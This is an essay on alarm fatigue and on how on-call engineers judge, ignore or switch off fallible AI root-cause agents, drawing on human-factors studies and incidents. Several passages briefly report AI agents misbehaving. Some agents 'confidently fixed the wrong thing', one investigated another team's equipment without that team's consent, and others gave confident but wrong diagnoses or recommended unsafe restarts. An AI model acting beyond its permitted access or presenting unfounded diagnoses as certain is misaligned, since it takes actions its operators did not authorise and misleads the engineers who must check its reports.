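Many diagnostic reports convey confidence through wording rather than a score. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, an experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions, participants agreed with an AI's answers less often and were more accurate overall when the AI used phrases such as "I'm not sure, but". They appeared to be more accurate because they relied less on its wrong answers.

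Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, show that this benefit depends on where the doubt appears. They gave 210 people recordings of a puzzle game in which a person described a piece and an AI, GPT-4.1, chose one and placed it. Most participants could not see the board and had to judge from the AI's message whether to accept the move. The researchers varied the message:

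| AI's message | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79% | 78% |
| With a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| With a description, and doubt expressed on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| With a description, and doubt expressed when the model's own estimate was uncertain | 60% | 50% |

Well-placed doubt led participants to accept far fewer wrong moves and only slightly fewer right ones. When the model's own uncertainty determined where doubt appeared, the result was worse than with a description alone, because participants accepted slightly fewer wrong moves but rejected many more right ones. The model's estimate was no better than chance at separating right from wrong on these moves, so the doubt was placed almost at random. Only the researchers, who knew the correct pieces, could place it well. Participants said what they would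 do but did not play the game themselves.

The precise description helped even though it expressed no doubt, because participants could compare it with the instruction. A diagnostic agent could similarly name the exact release it identified as the cause and the queries behind that conclusion, which would give an engineer something to check even if the agent's confidence was uninformative.

Language models' ordinary wording is a poor guide to which answers need checking. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75.3% of models' wrong answers contained no expression of doubt. Answers that expressed doubt were wrong 64.0% of the time, and those that didn't were wrong 40.2% of the time. Doubt was therefore a useful warning, but its absence gave little assurance. Agent C's unsure diagnoses were wrong about as often as the models' doubtful answers, but its sure ones were wrong only 5% of the time.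 An agent that reports as these models did is closer to Agent D, and an engineer would have to check nearly everything it said. Another confident error from such an agent would barely reduce the value of its wording, which is already low, but it may still damage the agent's reputation.

A confident tone also makes mistakes harder to notice. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people an AI's reasoning about a moral question, which in many cases contained a deliberate flaw. Words such as "definitely" and "clearly" lowered the odds that a reader would report an error by about 39% compared with a neutral tone, but did not change how much readers said they trusted the AI. Readers reported a problem in about two-thirds of the cases with a contradiction or an invented detail, but in only 39% of those with a missing step. Skipped steps are a common fault in diagnosis,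 as in the hypothetical checkout incident. If engineers read reports this way, they are more likely to act on a confident wrong diagnosis before discovering the error.

More detailed warnings do not necessarily solve this. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared several ways to display a language model's uncertainty. Marking individual words or word fragments made people agree with the AI more often overall. Marking uncertainty at the level of relations within the answer led people to open fewer links and run fewer web searches, apparently because they relied on the marks instead. Engineers who use a confidence label to decide what to check do much the same, so they can also take longer to discover that a label is misleading.

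## When ignoring a fallible tool is the reasonable choice

An engineer who stops reading an agent's diagnoses may be making a sound decision. Even an agent that is usually right takes time, because the engineer has to read each report, check it and recover from the errors that get past the check. If this takes more time than the correct diagnoses save, the team restores service sooner without the agent. This may be why some respondents to Splunk's survey reported slower recovery.

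### The break-even accuracy

A diagnosis saves time on average if

p·S − (1 − p)·L − V > 0

Here p is the share of diagnoses that are right, S is the number of minutes a right one saves, L is the number of minutes a wrong one wastes, and V is the number of minutes it takes to read and check any diagnosis.

Suppose S is 20 minutes, L is 40 and V is 5. Counting the time spent checking, a right diagnosis saves the engineer 15 minutes and a wrong one wastes 45. Three right diagnoses make up for one wrong one, so the agent has to be right more than 75% of the time to save time overall. If the check exposes every error, L falls to zero and a wrong diagnosis wastes only the five minutes spent checking. One right diagnosis then makes up for three wrong ones, so the agent only has to be right more than 25% of the time.

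Most real checks probably fall somewhere in between, since people can look at the contrary evidence and still miss the error, as some students did in the life-support experiment. The table shows the average minutes gained or lost per diagnosis:

| Agent's accuracy | Check exposes no errors | Check exposes half | Check exposes all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −15 | −5 | +5 |
| 70% | −3 | +3 | +9 |
| 90% | +9 | +11 | +13 |
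| Break-even accuracy | 75% | 62.5% | 25% |

Two teams could therefore make opposite decisions about the same 70% accurate agent and both be right. Using the agent saves up to nine minutes per diagnosis for a team with clear dashboards, but a team that learns nothing from its checks loses three minutes.

The engineer can also skip the check and act on the diagnosis immediately. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, compares ignoring, checking and obeying an alarm, using a rule credited to Yang. If a check always reveals the truth, checking is the best choice when

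C/A < p < 1 − C/B

C is the cost of a check, and p is the share of alarms that are true. A is how much better it is to act on a true alarm than to ignore it, and B is how much better it is to ignore a false alarm than to act on it. In the diagnosis example, C is 5, A is 20 and B is 40. The engineer should therefore ignore the agent's alarms if p is below 25%, check them if p is between 25% and 87.5%, and act on them without checking if p is higher.

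This advice changes when checks are slow. If a check takes 15 minutes, the lower limit rises to 75% and the upper limit falls to 62.5%, so checking is never the best choice. The engineer does best to ignore the agent if it is right less than about 67% of the time and to follow it unchecked otherwise. Following it unchecked would be reckless if a wrong diagnosis could do serious damage. If acting on one lost the engineer 400 minutes instead of 40, checking would again be the best choice for an agent that was right between 75% and about 96% of the time.

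People seem to follow a rule like this. Schuler combined 22 studies in which people used an imperfect aid while doing another task. As the share of true alarms rose, people checked less and obeyed more, and the two rates were equal when about 70% of alarms were true. However, only three of the publications recorded how often people checked alarms. Schuler also had 125 students look for threats in drone images with an alarm's help, and their behaviour moved closer to the rule as they gained experience.

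Engineers have a harder time applying such a rule because they rarely know p. If an agent has been right in seven of its first ten diagnoses, the 95% confidence interval for its long-run accuracy runs from 35% to 93%. Ten diagnoses are too few to tell whether an engineer who gives up on the agent at that point is right to do so.

### Why a good detector can raise mostly false alarms

Most research on ignoring tools concerns alarms, which can be wrong surprisingly often even when the detector is good. The reason is the base rate, the share of all events that are real problems. Suppose that a detector examines 1,000 events, of which 20 are real problems. It catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the rest:

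| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real problem | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| No problem | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 116 | 884 | 1,000 |

The positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are true. Here it is 18/116, or about 16%, so roughly five out of six alarms are false. But the detector handles 900 of the 1,000 events correctly, so a vendor could truthfully advertise it as 90% accurate.

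If 200 of the 1,000 events were real problems, the same detector would raise 180 true alarms and 80 false ones, a positive predictive value of 69%. When a team fixes its most common faults, it lowers the base rate, so a larger share of its alarms will be false even though the detector is as good as before.

People find it hard to work this out from percentages. Schuler describes a 1998 study in which Hoffrage and Gigerenzer asked 48 physicians how likely a disease was after a positive test. The physicians answered correctly in 10% of cases when given probabilities, and in 46% when given counts like those in the table. An engineer who hears that a detector "catches 90% of problems" may likewise expect 90% of its alarms to be real, and may soon feel misled when fewer are.

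### The cry-wolf effect and probability matching

In the cry-wolf effect, false alarms make people respond less to later true ones. In an experiment that Getty and colleagues published in 1995, people usually responded quickly when at least 39% of alarms were true, but slowly when only 25% were.

Bliss (1993), in *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon and its Effect*, measured how often 138 students responded to alarms while working on another task. The alarms were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms they could expect to be true, a habit called probability matching. The other 10% responded to nearly all alarms or almost none. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton reported the same pattern in 1995.

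Probability matching, or responding to alarms at the rate they are true, is a poor strategy if people can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 25 of 100 alarms are true, someone who ignores all of them makes the right decision 75 times. Someone who responds to 25 at random will respond to about six true alarms and ignore about 56 false ones, for a total of about 62 right decisions. If 75 of the 100 alarms are true, responding to all of them is better than matching by the same margin.

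The detector in the table raises 98 false alarms for 18 true ones, or about 5.4 false alarms for each true one. Ignoring every alarm is therefore better than responding to every alarm only if missing a real problem is less than 5.4 times as bad as responding to a false alarm. Missing an outage that stops all sales is probably worse than that, but missing a disk that will fill up next week may not be.

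### What people do when they can check an alarm

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, tested whether people still ignore alarms when they can check them. In four experiments, 256 students worked in a simulated chemical plant control room. An alarm system flagged containers that seemed faulty, and the students decided whether to have each container reworked while they also ordered supplies. The system caught 80% of the faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of the good ones. The researchers changed only how often containers were faulty, so that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the alarms were true, depending on the group.

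| Experiment | Students | Time needed for a check | Other tasks | Usual response when 10% of alarms were true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | No check possible | 1 | Ignored them |
| 2 | 80 | About 8 seconds | 1 | Checked them |
| 3 | 60 | About 14 seconds | 1 | Checked them |
| 4 | 60 | About 8 seconds | 2 | Ignored them |

In the first experiment, 35 students had alarms that were true half the time or less. Sixteen ignored more than 90% of the alarms, 16 responded to some, and three responded to nearly all. The groups with these alarms also completed more supply orders than those with more reliable alarms. Manzey and colleagues call ignoring the alarms rational under these conditions, but not safe.

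The students who ignored alarms did not necessarily distrust them. Wiczorek and Manzey, in *Is Operators’ Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, analyse what appears to be the same experiment and report the students' trust ratings. How often students responded depended on how many alarms they believed to be true, and trust ratings did not explain this link. Trust was lowest when half the alarms were true, which is when an alarm is least predictable. A student who knew that 90% of alarms were false could be fairly comfortable with the system and still ignore it. Similarly, an engineer may mute an agent because of a calculation rather than a loss of trust.

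The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared in the second experiment, where students could look up accurate data on each container. Even when 90% of the alarms were false, nobody ignored more than 90% of them. These students made the right decision on 98% of alarms. Students whose alarms were 90% true did so on 87%, because they often didn't check the data.

The students with the worst alarms probably checked more than was worthwhile. Under the scoring rules, checking an alarm that had a 90% chance of being false earned only 0.4 points more on average than ignoring it. Each check took about eight seconds, which a student could have spent on a supply order worth 1.5 points. Manzey and colleagues suggest that people feel worse about missing a real problem than about reacting to a false one, even when the penalty is the same.

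In the third experiment, nearly doubling the time a check took reduced checking only slightly. Adding a third task in the fourth experiment reduced it more. Students then ignored most alarms when 10% were true and obeyed most without checking when 70% were true, but they still checked most when 30% were true.

The fourth experiment is probably the most relevant to on-call teams, since an engineer in an outage may also be answering colleagues and writing customer updates. The third is less reassuring than it looks, because checking took only 14 seconds and always gave the right answer. An engineer may need 15 minutes to check a diagnosis and still be unsure afterward.

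### Acting on alarms and trusting silence

In 2001 and 2004, Meyer distinguished two ways of depending on an alarm system. Compliance is acting on an alarm when it sounds, and reliance is taking no precautions while it is silent. In theory, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and misses should reduce only reliance. Dixon and Wickens tested this with pilots flying a simulated drone and found that misses affected only reliance, but false alarms seemed to affect both.

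The effect was clearer in a later experiment. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students track a target with a joystick while watching a hard-to-read gauge. Some students had no alarm for the gauge, some had a perfect one, and two other groups had alarms that were right in 60% of trials. Each of these imperfect alarms made 32 errors in 80 trials, all false alarms for one group and all misses for the other.

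Students with the false alarms were worse at detecting gauge failures than students with no alarm. They also tracked the target less well than students with the perfect alarm, even in trials when no alarm sounded. For both groups, a silent alarm always meant there was no failure, but the students who had heard many false alarms apparently kept watching the gauge themselves. Students whose alarm missed failures did about as well at detecting failures as students with no alarm.

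Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, found a similar imbalance with a system that produced both false alarms and misses. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images after seeing a red or green signal. Students relied on the green signals when 95% of the red ones were right, but gave them no weight when only 75% of the red ones were right, even though 90% of the green signals were right in both groups. Manzey and colleagues did not find this effect in their experiments, so false alarms do not always reduce trust in the absence of an alarm.

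For a diagnostic agent, the equivalent of silence is reporting that a component is healthy or not mentioning it in a post. If the spillover occurs here too, a few wrong root-cause diagnoses could lead engineers to recheck components that the agent had correctly ruled out. The agent would then save them less time even when it was right.

False alarms can do less harm than missed problems. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots perform a flying task while an alert warned them of approaching aircraft. The basic alert made 10 false alarms and 10 misses in one experiment, and 16 false alarms and 4 misses in the other. Pilots complied less with the alert that made more false alarms, but they detected conflicts more accurately and performed the flying task better. False alarms were much more frequent in the study by Dixon and colleagues,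 which may explain why its findings seem to contradict these. Its alarm sounded in 80% of the trials without a failure, whereas Wickens and Colcombe's second alert sounded for 47% of the aircraft that posed no threat.

### The 70% estimate

In 2007 Wickens and Dixon estimated how reliable an aid has to be to help at all. They collected 35 comparisons from 16 studies in which people did a task with an imperfect aid and without one. They scored each comparison as positive if the aid significantly improved performance, negative if it significantly harmed it, and zero otherwise. The line they fitted through the scores crossed zero at a reliability of 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 77%. Below that point, an aid was more likely to harm performance than to improve it.

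Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration, excluding studies without a proper comparison, adding newer ones and measuring the size of each effect instead of only its statistical significance. Their line crossed zero at 65% reliability, close to the earlier estimate, but the confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%. Reliability explained only about a quarter of the variation in the results.

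The estimate also depends on two studies. Of the 12 that Rein and colleagues used, only these two found that an aid harmed performance, and without them the researchers could not have estimated a crossing point. Both came from the same research group and used similar tasks. In one of them, an aid with 60% reliability and many false alarms greatly harmed performance, while in a different study an aid with 67% reliability greatly improved performance in a simple visual search.

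The break-even formula helps explain why a single threshold is unlikely to fit every task. In the diagnosis example, the required accuracy ranged from 25% to 75%, depending only on how many errors the check exposed. Reliability in these studies also differs from diagnostic accuracy because it counts the times an aid correctly raises no alarm. By this measure, the detector in the base-rate example is 90% reliable, although 84% of its alarms are false. A diagnostic accuracy of 70% is therefore not enough reason on its own to keep an agent, nor is 65% enough to drop one.

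People may not make good use of an aid even when it is well worth using. In the experiment by Wiczorek and colleagues, students performed worse than they would have if they had simply obeyed every signal. The better signals had a sensitivity of 3.03, where zero means guessing. Students without signals scored about 1, and students with them scored 2.05 at first and 2.39 later. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* reports that people with an aid of about the same sensitivity also performed poorly, and that they used its judgments less efficiently than pairs of people used each other's. Some of the engineers who reject a good agent are probably making the same mistake.

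### Air traffic controllers and false conflict alerts

The cry-wolf effect does not always appear outside the laboratory. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, examined 495 alerts from live operations that warned controllers of aircraft flying too close together. Of these, 45% were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that the additional unanswered alerts were true or that controllers responded more slowly. Controllers had often redirected the aircraft before the alert sounded.

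This behaviour makes sense because more than half the alerts were true and missing a real conflict could be catastrophic. Controllers also watch the aircraft on their own screens, so they can often recognize a false alert with little effort. When a conflict was hard to visualize, they complied less with the alerts and relied more on the system to warn them.

Some air traffic controllers dismiss alerts when nearly all of them are false. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, by Diack, Blundell and Li, examined 315 conflict alerts in West African airspace over 11 months in 2023. Experts judged 313 of them false. In 229 cases, the system had registered a single aircraft as two because it failed to match the positions from two kinds of sensor. Of 26 controllers who answered a survey, 27% said they suppressed these alerts, and the other 73% said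 they analysed each one first. No accident or other incident resulted, possibly because the controllers had other, more accurate alerts.

Like the controllers in the 2009 study, an on-call engineer who knows a service well and has clear dashboards can form their own view and quickly dismiss a bad diagnosis.

### How far the findings apply to diagnoses

Ignoring a diagnosis is usually less dangerous than ignoring an alarm. If an engineer ignores a true alarm, nobody may notice the outage until customers complain. An engineer who ignores a correct diagnosis still knows about the outage and investigates it by hand, which takes 20 minutes longer in the example. Fear of missing something kept students checking alarms even when 90% were false, but it may do less to keep engineers reading an agent's posts.

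A diagnosis also takes longer to use than an alarm. The students in the chemical plant could ignore a red light without losing any time. An engineer has to read at least part of a diagnosis to judge whether it is plausible, and that time counts toward V even if they then reject it. Engineers can avoid spending any of this time only if they stop reading the posts, including the correct ones.

On the other hand, the explanation can make checking easier than it would be with only an alarm light. If a post blames a release that never reached the failing servers, an engineer who knows this can reject the diagnosis in seconds. An explanation that names a specific query to run can also turn a long investigation into a short check. But a plausible explanation may lead the engineer to skip the check, which raises L.

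Base rates matter for diagnoses as well, because some root causes are rare. Suppose a full connection pool causes 10 of a company's 200 incidents. An agent recognizes eight of them but also wrongly blames a full pool for 19 of the other 190 (10%). It is then right in only eight of the 27 cases where it names this cause, or about 30%. The same agent could be right much more often about common causes, so its overall accuracy would be a poor guide to this diagnosis.

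False alarms also limit the accuracy of an agent that investigates every alert. If only 16% of alerts are real and the agent always names a root cause, at most 16% of its diagnoses can be right. An agent that can report that nothing is wrong avoids this limit, but some of the agents Dalal and colleagues tested described incidents on a healthy system.

Hard incidents can also cancel out the time saved on easier ones. Suppose an agent is right in 88% of the easier incidents and none of the hard ones, much like GPT-5 on Wang and colleagues' ticket system. With the original figures of 20, 40 and 5 minutes, it saves an average of about eight minutes on each easier incident and loses 45 on each hard one. The agent wastes time overall if more than about 15% of incidents are hard. A team would do best to use it only for the easier incidents, but engineers often can't tell how hard an incident is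 until they have investigated it.

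## How teams move from ignoring a tool to switching it off

An engineer who has lost patience with a diagnostic agent can do several things short of switching it off. Anyone can read less of each post, leave posts unread or silence the notifications, and none of this needs permission. Stopping the agent for everyone usually takes an administrator, and ending its contract takes a manager. The steps also differ in what the team can still find out about the agent afterward:

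| Step | What happens | Who can usually do it | Evidence that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skimming | Engineers read only part of each post | Any engineer | All posts |
| Ignoring | Engineers leave the posts unread | Any engineer | All posts, if someone looks later |
| Muting | Someone silences notifications or moves the posts to a separate channel | Any engineer for themselves, a channel administrator for everyone | All posts, but few people see them |
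| Raising a threshold | The agent posts only above a higher level of confidence or severity | The agent's administrator | Only the posts that pass, unless the agent stores the rest |
| Disabling | The agent stops investigating | The agent's administrator | Old posts only |
| Removing | The company ends the contract and disconnects the agent | A manager or budget holder | Possibly nothing |

Teams don't have to go through these steps in order. One team may remove an agent after a month's trial without anyone muting it first, and another may skim its posts for years.

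Skimming an agent's reports can be sensible. *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (2026) describes agents that analysed failures in nightly software tests at Westermo, a maker of industrial network equipment. Engineers there valued the log evidence in the reports even when they rejected the proposed root cause. A reader who skips the diagnosis and goes to the logs may therefore still benefit from the agent, but one who reads only the headline won't see the evidence needed to check it.

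Raising a threshold helps only if the agent's confidence scores are informative. Otherwise the team just gets fewer posts of the same quality.

Other teams can also disable part of an agent by withdrawing their data. An agent that investigates a whole company's systems needs data that belongs to the network, database and application teams. In LeadDev's *Your AI agent just blamed the network team. Now what?* (2026), an engineer who spent two years building such agents warns that if the network team finds an agent has been investigating its equipment without its consent, there will be a political dispute that no amount of accuracy will settle. If the network team withdrew its data, the agent would keep posting but would be unable to diagnose many network faults.

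### What engineers report about incident agents

Nobody appears to have published measurements of how often teams mute, disable or remove diagnostic agents. The available evidence is a handful of accounts, many from people who build or sell these tools.

In *AI Doesn't Replace On-Call Judgment*, an engineer describes an early AI tool that posted an unverified hypothesis in a live incident channel. The incident commander, who coordinates the response, lost time on a lead with no evidence behind it. The engineer concluded that a tool that is sometimes brilliant and sometimes confidently wrong is worse than no tool, because users cannot tell which kind of answer they are getting. This conclusion is too strong if a wrong answer is quick to expose, as the break-even formula shows, but it describes how the error felt to someone who watched it happen.

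The engineer went on to build another AI tool, which names a cause only if at least one independent data source confirms it and otherwise reports insufficient evidence.

RunLLM's *When Your AI-Powered RCA Spews Pages of Useless Text* gives the best description of engineers ignoring an agent. It quotes a staff engineer at a database company whose agent, apparently not RunLLM's, produced a "wall of text" during incidents and needed constant correction. Most of the engineers let it run in its own thread and ignored it, though they sometimes checked afterward whether its diagnosis matched what they had done. Another team told RunLLM it had started copying logs into ChatGPT by hand because the answers were better than those from the product it was paying for. That team still used AI for diagnosis but had rejected a particular tool. RunLLM sells a competing product, so it has a reason to repeat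 such stories.

An agent can also lose its users by giving advice that is too general to help. In *Why AI SRE tools don't work (and what we're doing differently)*, Wei reports trying several AI tools with a colleague while they worked on infrastructure at the games company Roblox, and finding that none worked. The tools could not interpret internal names such as "chi1" or query the company's own deployment systems, so they gave advice like "Check your logs", which the engineers would have done anyway. Wei now sells a tool meant to solve this problem.

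Mandala, in *I Put an AI Agent in My Incident Workflow for 7 Days*, describes a more mixed experience with an agent that could summarize alerts and suggest causes and fixes but could not change anything. It sounded very confident even when it was wrong, rated some minor problems as critical and recommended restarts that were unsafe without further checks. It also saved time by summarizing alerts and grouping duplicates. Mandala recommends keeping such an agent as long as a human checks its suggestions and approves any action.

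In July 2026, CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, published an account of a meeting of senior operations engineers in Bengaluru. The engineers described agents that confidently fixed the wrong thing and agents whose reasoning nobody could reconstruct afterward. The account gives no count of such cases and does not cover what the teams did next.

The incident-software company incident.io makes the most direct claim about switching off, warning in its buyer's guide, *AI Root Cause Analysis* (2026), that when an AI suggests 15 possible causes, "you stop trusting it and turn it off". The company advises buyers to look for a tool whose suggestions are relevant more than 80% of the time, even if it misses many causes, because engineers can keep investigating on their own after a miss. It gives no figures on how many teams have turned a tool off, and its example involves too many suggestions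 rather than a few confident errors.

None of these accounts documents a team disabling its agent after particular wrong diagnoses. They are stronger evidence that engineers ignore agents than that teams switch them off because of a few confident errors.

### How one person's mute becomes a team's policy

Engineers on the same team can have very different experiences of the same agent. Suppose six engineers each receive three diagnoses from an agent that is right 70% of the time. Each engineer has about a 22% chance of getting at least two wrong diagnoses, but there is about a 77% chance that at least one of the six will. If that engineer administers the incident channel, they may mute the agent for everyone.

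Stories can spread one person's opinion to colleagues who have hardly used the agent. A wrong diagnosis that prolonged an outage will probably come up in the postmortem and in later conversations. People have little reason to discuss the short incident that follows a correct one. In an invented example, an agent gets 28 of 40 diagnoses right, and engineers talk about ten of the 12 errors but only five of the 28 successes. A new colleague who hears all 15 stories would think the agent is right a third of the time, although every story is true and the real figure is 70%.

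A muted agent is likely to stay muted if nobody is responsible for it. The on-call engineer wants to resolve the incident, and the person who bought the agent may not know it is muted. A manager may also keep paying for an agent that every engineer ignores.

One example of an owner is a two-person team at STCLab, which makes software for managing online traffic. In an account published by CNCF (2026), the engineers say that when their agent gets an investigation wrong, they first ask whether their written instructions covered the case. They maintain seven sets of these instructions, which include details such as which logs do not exist for a given service. They report that a summary now takes less than two minutes to read, compared with 15 to 20 minutes to do the same first investigation by hand.

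The two engineers who receive the wrong diagnoses can also correct the agent. In a larger company, an on-call engineer may be unable to change the agent, so muting it may be the only option. STCLab's account is not neutral evidence about how often this approach works, because the team is describing its own success and CNCF hosts the agent the team uses.

Teams also tend to lack a record that could counter stories about the tool's mistakes. *AI-Assisted Incident Response*, a tianpan.co blog post, claims that almost no team records when an engineer overrides an AI's diagnosis. The post gives no data, but the claim is consistent with the unused thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons at iLert.

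Grafana's *A tale of two incident responses* shows what such a record might contain. It compares the company's AI assistant with its on-call engineer on the same incident. The assistant took eight minutes to trace the problem to a faulty database query in a recent change, and the engineer took 28. Grafana sells monitoring software, so it would naturally publish a case in which its product did well. But a team with 20 comparisons like this, including the failures, could draw on more than remembered errors when discussing whether to switch off its agent.

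Switching an agent off is also easier than bringing it back. One administrator can disable it during a bad night, but whoever wants it back must persuade colleagues who remember why it was switched off. The engineer writing for LeadDev claims that a system that guesses when uncertain "will lose the trust of your operations team exactly once", and that a loss of trust can delay a project by several months. These are one builder's impressions, and engineers sometimes change their minds. *Log-Insight* (2026) describes engineers who at first hesitated to act on an AI tool's summaries during outages but adopted the tool once they could verify the evidence behind each hypothesis.

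### Alarms on hospital monitors

More evidence about switching off comes from hospitals, where nurses deal with alarm fatigue every day. *Nurses' Perceptions and Practices Toward Clinical Alarms* (Sowan, Tarriela and colleagues, 2015) cites an average of 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day in intensive care. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses* (Lewandowska, Weisbrot and colleagues, 2020) cites estimates that 85% to 99% of alarms are false or clinically insignificant. In one study it reviewed, 63.8% of 2,184 alarms were false.

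Sowan and colleagues surveyed all 39 nurses in a transplant and cardiac unit in the United States about two and a half months after the unit installed new heart monitors. All but one agreed that nuisance alarms reduce trust and cause staff to turn alarms off when they should not. In a 2011 national survey, 78% of about 4,100 respondents agreed with the same statement. These answers are opinions about what staff do, so they don't show how many nurses had switched off an alarm themselves.

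In *AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units*, Ali and Alharbi (2024) surveyed 216 nurses at two hospitals in Makkah, Saudi Arabia. Of these, 65.7% reported that they deactivate or mute persistent alarms, and 56% had lost trust in alarms because of false ones. Those who muted alarms scored higher on an alarm fatigue scale (31.4 compared with 27.4 for the others). Fatigue may lead nurses to mute alarms, but nurses on the noisiest units may also simply be more fatigued and mute more alarms.

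*The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues, 2026) gives another widely repeated figure, that 93% of nurses reported that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. Lewandowska and colleagues, whose review is the source for this figure, report only that 93% thought alarm fatigue may have this effect.

The unit Sowan and colleagues studied had some of the conditions that can turn individual habits into common practice. It had no policy on managing alarms, and only 29% of its nurses said they had to document alarm settings, compared with 71% nationally. One nurse had watched several colleagues sit at the nursing desk and listen to alarms without responding. But written rules may not be enough to prevent muting, because nearly 77% of the nurses in Ali and Alharbi's survey reported having an alarm policy.

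Some patients have died after staff switched off or missed an alarm. Bråberg and colleagues describe a patient whose alarms someone turned off after an operation and did not turn back on. The patient developed breathing problems that nobody noticed, and died. Another patient died from a lack of oxygen while the monitoring equipment was off. Lewandowska and colleagues report 98 harmful events in the United States between January 2009 and June 2012 that involved a wrong or delayed response to an alarm. Eighty of these events ended in death. They include cases where staff heard an alarm too late or misjudged it, so the figures don't show how many deaths followed a decision to switch an alarm off.

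### The altitude warning at Guam

On 6 August 1997, Korean Air Flight 801 crashed into Nimitz Hill while approaching Guam's airport. The crash killed 228 of the 254 people on board, according to *Boeing 747-300*, a page by the US aviation regulator, the FAA. The radar facility at Guam had a minimum safe altitude warning, which alerts air traffic controllers when an aircraft flies too low. Investigators found that the warning could sound in almost none of the airspace around the island.

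*Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997) attributes this to a deliberate change meant to end numerous nuisance alerts. The settings, which staff at Guam had prepared in March 1993, restricted the warning to a ring between 54 and 55 nautical miles out. That ring covers about 3.6% of the area within 55 nautical miles and excludes the final approach to the runway.

The NTSB, the US agency that investigates air crashes, concluded that the probable cause was the captain's failure to properly brief and fly the approach and the other two crew members' failure to monitor it effectively. It also listed contributing factors: the captain's fatigue, the airline's training, and the FAA's intentional inhibition of the warning and failure to manage the system adequately. The FAA's page gives "reliability concerns" as the reason for the inhibition.

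The staff at Guam had left the warning system running but changed a setting that determined where it applied, which made it almost useless. A diagnostic agent could end up in the same state if an administrator set its confidence threshold so high that it hardly ever posted. It would still appear on a list of active tools, and an engineer might take the lack of posts to mean that it had found nothing.

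### The general alarm on Deepwater Horizon

The drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, killing 11 workers. That July, Mike Williams, the chief electronics technician for the rig's owner, Transocean, told federal investigators that someone had set the general alarm to "inhibited". According to Claims Journal (2010), he testified that rig managers did not want false alarms to wake people at three in the morning.

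WBUR's *Worker* (2010) reports that the sensors for fire, explosive gas and toxic gas were still on and sending readings to a computer, but the sound and light alarms were off. Williams had asked about the settings in 2009 and got the same explanation about false alarms. PBS's *Oil rig alarm system was disabled before explosion technician says* reports that the settings had been in place for a year before the explosion. Williams thought a fully working system would probably have sounded an alarm before the blast. Fox News' *Rig worker fire alarm system on Gulf rig disabled before oil spill* reports that workers instead had to raise the alarm over the loudspeakers.

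gCaptain's *Critical Alarms*, an article on a site for maritime professionals, disputes the claim that the alarm was disabled. It explains that inhibiting an alarm on this kind of control system stops only the automatic response. The alarm still sounded for the two people on watch on the bridge, while others monitored alarms in the engine control room and on the drill floor. With 126 people aboard, the article argues, the rig did not need a computer to sound the general alarm automatically.

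If that description is right, the managers had arranged for a person to decide whether a sensor reading should set off the sirens. This can be a reasonable response to false alarms, as long as the people on watch have time to judge each one and know that everyone else depends on them. In an emergency that develops within minutes, even a short delay can remove much of the alarm's benefit.

An on-call team could do something similar by sending an agent's posts to one engineer, who forwards only the convincing ones. This would protect everyone else from wrong diagnoses and keep the evidence. But that engineer would have to check every post, and a correct diagnosis could sit unread while they were busy.

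### Checks on program code

Programmers faced the same problem with static analysis tools, which look for likely errors in a program's code without running it. In 2010, Bessey and colleagues, who had developed a commercial static analysis tool, described how false reports led programmers to dismiss true ones. Programmers who distrusted the tool were quick to label reports of complicated errors as false, which made the tool's record look worse and reduced trust further.

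An on-call team could fall into the same cycle. An engineer who expects an agent to be wrong may glance at a correct diagnosis of an unfamiliar fault, reject it, and tell colleagues the agent made another error. The agent's reputation with the team would then get worse even if its accuracy had not changed.

Google has rules for switching off noisy checks. Its programmers can mark a warning as not useful, and the company can disable a check that draws too many of these complaints until its author improves it. The rest of the tool stays on, and there is a record of why the check was disabled and someone responsible for fixing it.

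A rule like this might stop a diagnostic agent from posting about databases after several bad diagnoses but let it keep posting about network faults. It would not fully prevent the cycle that Bessey and colleagues described, because people can mark a correct warning as not useful when they don't understand it. A team would need to check some of the rejected diagnoses against the confirmed causes.

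### A hospital's sepsis alerts

In 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital paused the alerts from a model that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The Covid-19 pandemic had changed the mix of patients, and the model was raising too many false alerts. The hospital made this decision for everyone, unlike a nurse who silences a bedside monitor. The pause spared staff the interruptions, but without a comparison group it would be hard to tell whether it helped or harmed patients.

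Some newer hospital alerts have better reported results. Johns Hopkins University reports that its sepsis tool, which hospitals began using in 2023, has reduced deaths by nearly 20% in dozens of hospitals (HealthDay, *FDA Approves AI Sepsis Tool That Detects Infection Hours Earlier Than Doctors*, 2026). Nahass and colleagues studied alerts that automatically call an emergency team to a patient (summarized in Cheng, *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, 2026). Fewer inpatients died when the alerts were in use, and the team was called out more often, though other changes at the hospital could explain part of the difference.

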